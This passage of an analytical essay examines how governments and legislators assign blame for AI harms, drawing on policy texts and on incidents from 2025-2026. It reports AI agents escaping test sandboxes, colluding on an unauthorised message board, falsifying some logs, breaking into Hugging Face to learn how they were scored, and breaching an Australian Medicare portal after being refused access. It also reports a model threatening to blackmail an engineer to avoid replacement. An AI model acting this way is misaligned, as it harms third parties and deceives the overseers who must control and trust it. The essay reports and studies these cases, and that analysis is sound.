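In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, focused on people with bad intentions. Its examples were weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and it did not mention loss of control over AI. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised protection from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions". The release also announced a new team at the institute to work on criminal misuse.

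It did appear ten days later. In a statement to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle cited the first *International AI Safety Report*, the 2025 predecessor of the review by Bengio and colleagues. He warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the country must not ignore them. He described these as future risks whose full extent nobody yet knew. So Kyle may have put criminals first because he thought they were the more immediate and better understood danger, not because he thought the harm they did was worse.

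Kyle also said that the institute would not focus on bias, which is often unintended. He said that it had never concentrated on bias, and his department already had another programme on it, so the decision may not reflect a preference for dangers with a culprit.

In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) also justified the new name by saying it matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". This is one of the few cases in which an official openly connects a decision about AI dangers with what the public wants. However, he was explaining a name, and had said in the press release that the institute's work would not change. The institute's first grants under the new name support this. According to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, researchers could get up to £200,000 for work on keeping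 very capable systems under human control, as well as on preventing misuse.

On security, America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025, likewise concentrates on foreign adversaries, cyberattacks and weapons. It also calls for research on controlling AI systems, mainly because the armed forces and others can't safely rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict. That is a concern about dependable equipment and doesn't involve seeing the AI as an adversary.

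The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, gives loss of control more prominence. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four "systemic risks": loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. "Systemic" refers to how widely the harm could spread and doesn't imply that nobody causes it. None of the four closely resembles the savings collapse.

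### The president and the rogue AI

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Fortune (2023) reported that *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* "helped inspire" it. In the film, a sentient AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, had recently watched it with him and told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

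That goes further than Reed's remark, which implies that Biden was worried before he saw the film. Drezner quotes more of the Associated Press report in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*. Biden had also seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second recording. Those examples suggest misuse, and the film may have added little to them.

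Still, if Reed's account is accurate, a villain doesn't have to be human to alarm a president. But the story isn't evidence that officials worry about harm without a culprit, because the film's AI, the Entity, is the culprit. Viewers can see that the Entity has a mind and hostile aims, but an official who reads about a real AI agent's theft has to work out from logs whether the agent had any aims.

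### Other reasons for the wording

Official texts show which dangers their writers emphasised, but writers can emphasise a danger for reasons unrelated to how bad it seems.

One explanation is that governments write for the agencies they have. The British institute works with the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. These bodies have long dealt with criminals or hostile states, but not with software that pursues its own aims.

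Criminal law also helps legislators separate harm they want to prevent from harm they allow. An AI that runs a successful business could cost its competitors a billion dollars without doing anything wrong. A law that lists crimes such as theft and extortion excludes this loss, and courts already know what those words mean. Legislators could choose such a list for its precision without being angry at machines.

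Officials also had more evidence about some dangers than others. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that deepfakes were already doing damage, while the evidence on rogue or deceptive AI was limited but growing, and experts disagreed about it. The committee described an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early might be unnecessary, but waiting for proof might mean acting too late. The committee wrote this in September 2025, about ten months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

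The committee's description of this evidence may reveal more about how officials see AI than the law does. The committee first grouped loss of control with malfunctions, as Bengio and colleagues do, citing a game-playing system that drove a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. But it introduced its next examples with "Beyond malfunctions". In these tests, one model falsely claimed to be a human with poor eyesight, another cheated at chess, and a third threatened to blackmail an engineer about to replace it. The committee's staff apparently felt "malfunction" no longer fitted once a system lied or made threats. This is some evidence that officials can come to see an AI as more than faulty equipment, but it doesn't show that they thought the resulting harm was any worse.

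Bargaining can also change a law's wording. In New York, the technology industry had pressed for weaker rules, according to Andrews, and Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a common standard with California. The law firm Davis Polk reports that she approved the RAISE Act on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, they then replaced much of the text with California's. This removed the reference to intent, recklessness and gross negligence. Someone who compared the two versions without knowing about the negotiations might conclude that legislators had changed their minds about whether machines can have intentions.

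## Whom did officials blame when AI systems broke into real networks?

Legislators in California and New York wrote about disasters that hadn't happened. Officials elsewhere have since had to respond to real cases of AI systems breaking into networks, and in most of these cases no human had wanted the break-in. Their statements give some idea of whom officials name when the culprit isn't obvious.

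### An attack with people behind it

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its Claude models for espionage, and attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in only for a handful of important decisions.

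The AI therefore did most of the hacking, as in Carro and Lagnado's story about a man who orders a theft, but officials focused on the people giving the orders. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, described the campaign as a foreign adversary's use of a commercial AI system. His committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify at a hearing that December. It also invited executives from other technology companies, which suggests members wanted advice at least as much as an explanation.

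Congress couldn't question the hackers, so it questioned the company whose product they had misused. Summoning the company doesn't necessarily mean that Congress blamed it.

### The agents that wanted to know their score

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, then sent two researchers to OpenAI for six days, along with one from the research group Redwood Research. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports their finding that more than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

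METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the system that scored them worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test. Nothing in METR's account suggests that they wanted to hurt Hugging Face. But the agents hardly attacked by accident, because they worked together and the attack served a purpose. If an AI agent can knowingly choose anything, they intended the harm as a means to an end, without malice, like the chief executive who cut his staff's pay.

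This motive is a reasonable interpretation of the evidence, but it could be wrong. METR had to infer it from records, some of which the agents had falsified. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated showed an agent disguising what it was doing, although METR described the falsification it found as small-scale. The researchers mostly examined a single week of activity. They also couldn't question the internal model behind 95% of the attack, according to Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management.

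Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI in September. His letter to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, referred to "AI models going rogue" and accused the agents of "autonomous collusion", which implies intent. But he said he was more alarmed by evidence that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he called this decision "reckless". He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions.

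Recklessness is worse than negligence because it means noticing a danger and going ahead anyway. Hawley was therefore accusing people at OpenAI of making a bad choice themselves, in addition to whatever the agents chose. METR's assessment can't confirm this because it did not establish when OpenAI learned what the agents were doing.

Other legislators paid less attention to what OpenAI had known. According to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. Bernie Sanders, an independent, announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and to pause advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules. He said the companies were losing control of the technology and that it was irresponsible for society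 to let them continue. Both men wanted to prevent something worse, and they could pursue that without settling who was to blame for the last attack.

### The agent that got past a refusal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test when it broke into an Australian government portal that had blocked its access to some information. The portal holds statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the break-in in August and emailed the government on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the break-in public two weeks later.

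Albanese seems to have blamed both the agent for misbehaving and OpenAI for not stopping it. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, he makes the agent sound wilful, saying it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer, if you like", though "if you like" suggests he knew he was speaking loosely. Anews' *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government website* (2026) reports that he also said AI "can go its own way", but added that OpenAI knew it needed "better protocols".

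His deputy, Richard Marles, judged the damage separately from the conduct. The agent had taken aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. "The impact is relatively minor, but the incident is very serious," Marles said in an interview quoted in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). Harm magnification would have led him to exaggerate the impact, but he played it down. However, he also had to reassure the public about a website his own government ran, so he had a reason to make the damage sound small whatever he privately thought.

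Marles called the episode a warning that companies have to develop AI with enormous care. If he was thinking about what a more capable agent might do to a more sensitive system, he could reasonably treat the incident as a high priority without considering the loss of some health statistics a disaster.

Much of the ministers' anger was about how OpenAI told the government about the break-in. Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to do so and then wrote to a public mailbox. Humans, not the agent, made those decisions, and people would probably have blamed OpenAI for them even if everyone had agreed that the AI was to blame for the break-in.

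The government had also been slow. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed OpenAI's email about 36 hours after it arrived. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Staffers worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. They may have feared blame, but a press office would prefer to announce bad news itself even without that fear.

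### An apology in Sydney

On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began his appearance before an Australian parliamentary committee on AI with an apology, saying that OpenAI "should have handled our responsibilities better". The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

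Kwon said that AI agents could do unintended things "in an accidental way, which is what happened here", but that other people might use them to do harm intentionally. The break-in was accidental in the sense that nobody at OpenAI wanted it, but the agent seems to have broken in to get an answer after a refusal. Calling it an accident leaves out that purpose and makes the company look careless at worst.

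He also suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites from AI agents. The advice is sensible, and the minister responsible for the old portal had already asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. But the advice also shifts a little responsibility onto the victim, as some of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors did when they could no longer blame the AI.

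The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) cites an August survey in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% saw it as an opportunity. The survey can't show whether ministers were following public opinion when they blamed OpenAI, because it came before the public knew about the break-in and because people can see AI as a risk without blaming the AI.

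### Punishing a failure to prevent

In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the break-in. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that AI companies will have to report incidents, and that a new regulator will test models and have the power to impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

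Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the press release in which the prime minister still blamed "a rogue AI agent" for infiltrating the websites. One recommendation lists "misaligned behaviour" among the things companies might have to report. The government published the recommendations but not the findings behind them, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers thought OpenAI had been negligent.

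OpenAI will probably not face a penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law. The Australian Federal Police said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. That narrower reason leaves open whether a prosecutor could have made a case.

The government is considering a separate offence of failing to prevent such incidents. Prosecutors might not need to show that anyone at the company wanted the break-in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". In his comparison, the AI is a gun and the person to blame is whoever left it lying around. This is the clearest case of an official treating an AI's act as human carelessness.

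### Who was holding the hammer?

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests, after reaching the internet from test environments that were supposed to be isolated. The company found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*. Meta disclosed a similar incident and said that Irregular, the outside company running the test, had set it up incorrectly.

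The main official response covering Anthropic's incidents is an industry-wide investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The FTC plans to demand information and testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, even though METR's part in the Hugging Face affair was to investigate it. As in the espionage case, then, being questioned is weak evidence of being blamed. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) notes that the agency has not said whether it has found any violations.

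When asked about the Medicare portal at an event in September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and the idea that they have "wills and desires of their own" (Townhall, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, 2026). He said that when companies claimed their agents had broken loose, audit trails showed that the agents had been told to do what they did. He compared AI to a hammer and said that the man who wielded it should face the consequences.

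This description may fit some of the cybersecurity tests, which presumably asked the models to break into something, though not into real organisations' systems. It fits the Medicare case poorly. The agent was asked for health statistics and broke into a government website, which is not how a tool like a hammer behaves. Marles said that the agent's task was "benign", and OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". Unless Ferguson knew of unpublished instructions, he was treating a case of misalignment as though someone had ordered the break-in.

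Ferguson was also accusing the companies of more than negligence. His comparison fits a man who swings a hammer at a window to break it better than one who carelessly leaves a hammer on a ladder.

Ferguson took a different view of a developer's responsibility in 2024, when the FTC acted against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. He argued that penalising a developer because other people could use its tool to deceive stretched the agency's authority.

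Ferguson's two positions are compatible if the person responsible is always the tool's user. A customer who writes fake reviews is the user of Rytr's software, but when a company tests its own agents, the company is the user. On this reading, Ferguson places less blame on the developer when someone outside the company did wrong. Neither position depends on how bad the harm was.

### The incidents side by side

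| Incident | Human attacker | Whom or what officials named | Harm done | Remedy sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude, disclosed November 2025 | Yes, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state | A foreign adversary | Break-ins at a few of about thirty targets | Testimony from Anthropic and other technology companies |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | Rogue AI models, and OpenAI for continuing its tests | Break-in at a company that hosts AI models | Senate investigation; FTC investigation; a proposed pause in advanced development |
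| Medicare portal, June 2026 | No | A rogue AI agent, and OpenAI for poor protocols and late notice | Access to non-public files, with no sign of access to patient records | Compulsory reporting, a new regulator and possibly a new criminal offence |
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 2026 | No | The people who instruct AI tools, in Ferguson's general remarks | Break-ins at three organisations | FTC investigation |

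The remedies in the last three rows all target companies, as we would expect if officials had recast the AI's act as a company's negligence, but their statements only partly fit that description. Hawley accused OpenAI of recklessness, and Ferguson thinks companies gave the orders. Albanese came closest to alleging negligence when he complained about protocols, but he still described the agent as having ignored a refusal.

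Officials can also blame an AI's maker without blaming the AI any less. Carro and Lagnado's readers blamed both, and Hawley did too when he called the agents' collusion alarming and OpenAI's conduct worse.

### Why the remedies fall on companies

The simplest explanation is that only a company can answer a summons or pay a fine. Briskey's committee could not have called the agent to Sydney. An official who was certain the AI was to blame would still have written to Altman, so the remedies can't show whom officials blamed. Their statements are better evidence, because Albanese could easily have condemned the agent. But politicians also choose their words to support the action they can take.

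Ferguson's words fit his government's policy particularly well. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, and that experts doubt whether American law covers rogue agents. If the agents are tools, existing law looks adequate, because a person is always using them. If they can act in ways nobody chose, the case for new rules is stronger. Ferguson may sincerely believe that AI systems have no will, but that belief is also convenient for an administration that wants to avoid regulating them.

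Albanese had the opposite incentive, because an AI acting on its own supported his argument for new rules. He was in New York to call for international action on AI, and he described the break-in as a "clear illustration" of why Australia was setting standards. FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) discusses whether the timing of his announcement was a coincidence.

The damage also differed. A state that spies on companies and government agencies may use what it learns for years, while the Medicare agent obtained some statistics and file names. Officials may have talked more about an adversary in the first case because of what was taken and who had it. In Australia, the size of the response depended little on the size of the loss, since a break-in that the prime minister called minor led to a new regulator.

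Even that response is hard to attribute to a single incident. Albanese had announced an AI office earlier in the year, before his government knew about the break-in. The US FTC had taken early steps in its investigation before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The incidents may have given officials a reason to speed up existing plans.

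The companies' own disclosures may also have influenced officials. When Anthropic announced the espionage campaign, it named a state-sponsored group as the attacker. OpenAI told Australia about its own agent and described what the agent had done as unintended. In each case, officials started with an account from a company that had an interest in how they assigned blame. They didn't simply accept it, since Albanese and Hawley were both much harsher about OpenAI than the company was about itself. But they could hardly have blamed a foreign government for the Medicare break-in after OpenAI had said that its own model did it.

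Comparisons are also limited to incidents that have been disclosed. Kwon agreed that the Australian government might never have discovered the break-in if OpenAI had not emailed. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents, and most of those incidents have had no parliamentary hearing. The ones that reached a prime minister or a senator are probably the most embarrassing, so officials may have treated the companies more harshly than they would in a typical case.

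Only one of the four incidents in the table had a human attacker. It was also the only one that involved a foreign state, the only one in 2025 and the only one in which a customer turned a company's product against others. Any of these differences could explain why officials talked about it differently. Adding more incidents without a human attacker would not separate these explanations, because there would still be only one incident with a human attacker to compare them with.

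A human hacker who broke into the same Medicare portal and took the same files would make a much better comparison, particularly if the government learned of it equally late. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* mentions a possible smaller test, another hack that OpenAI reported to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, about a week before Kwon's appearance in Sydney. If officials were angry mainly because the email about the June case came late, they should have been much milder about this one. But they were already angry with OpenAI by then, so the comparison wouldn't be clean.
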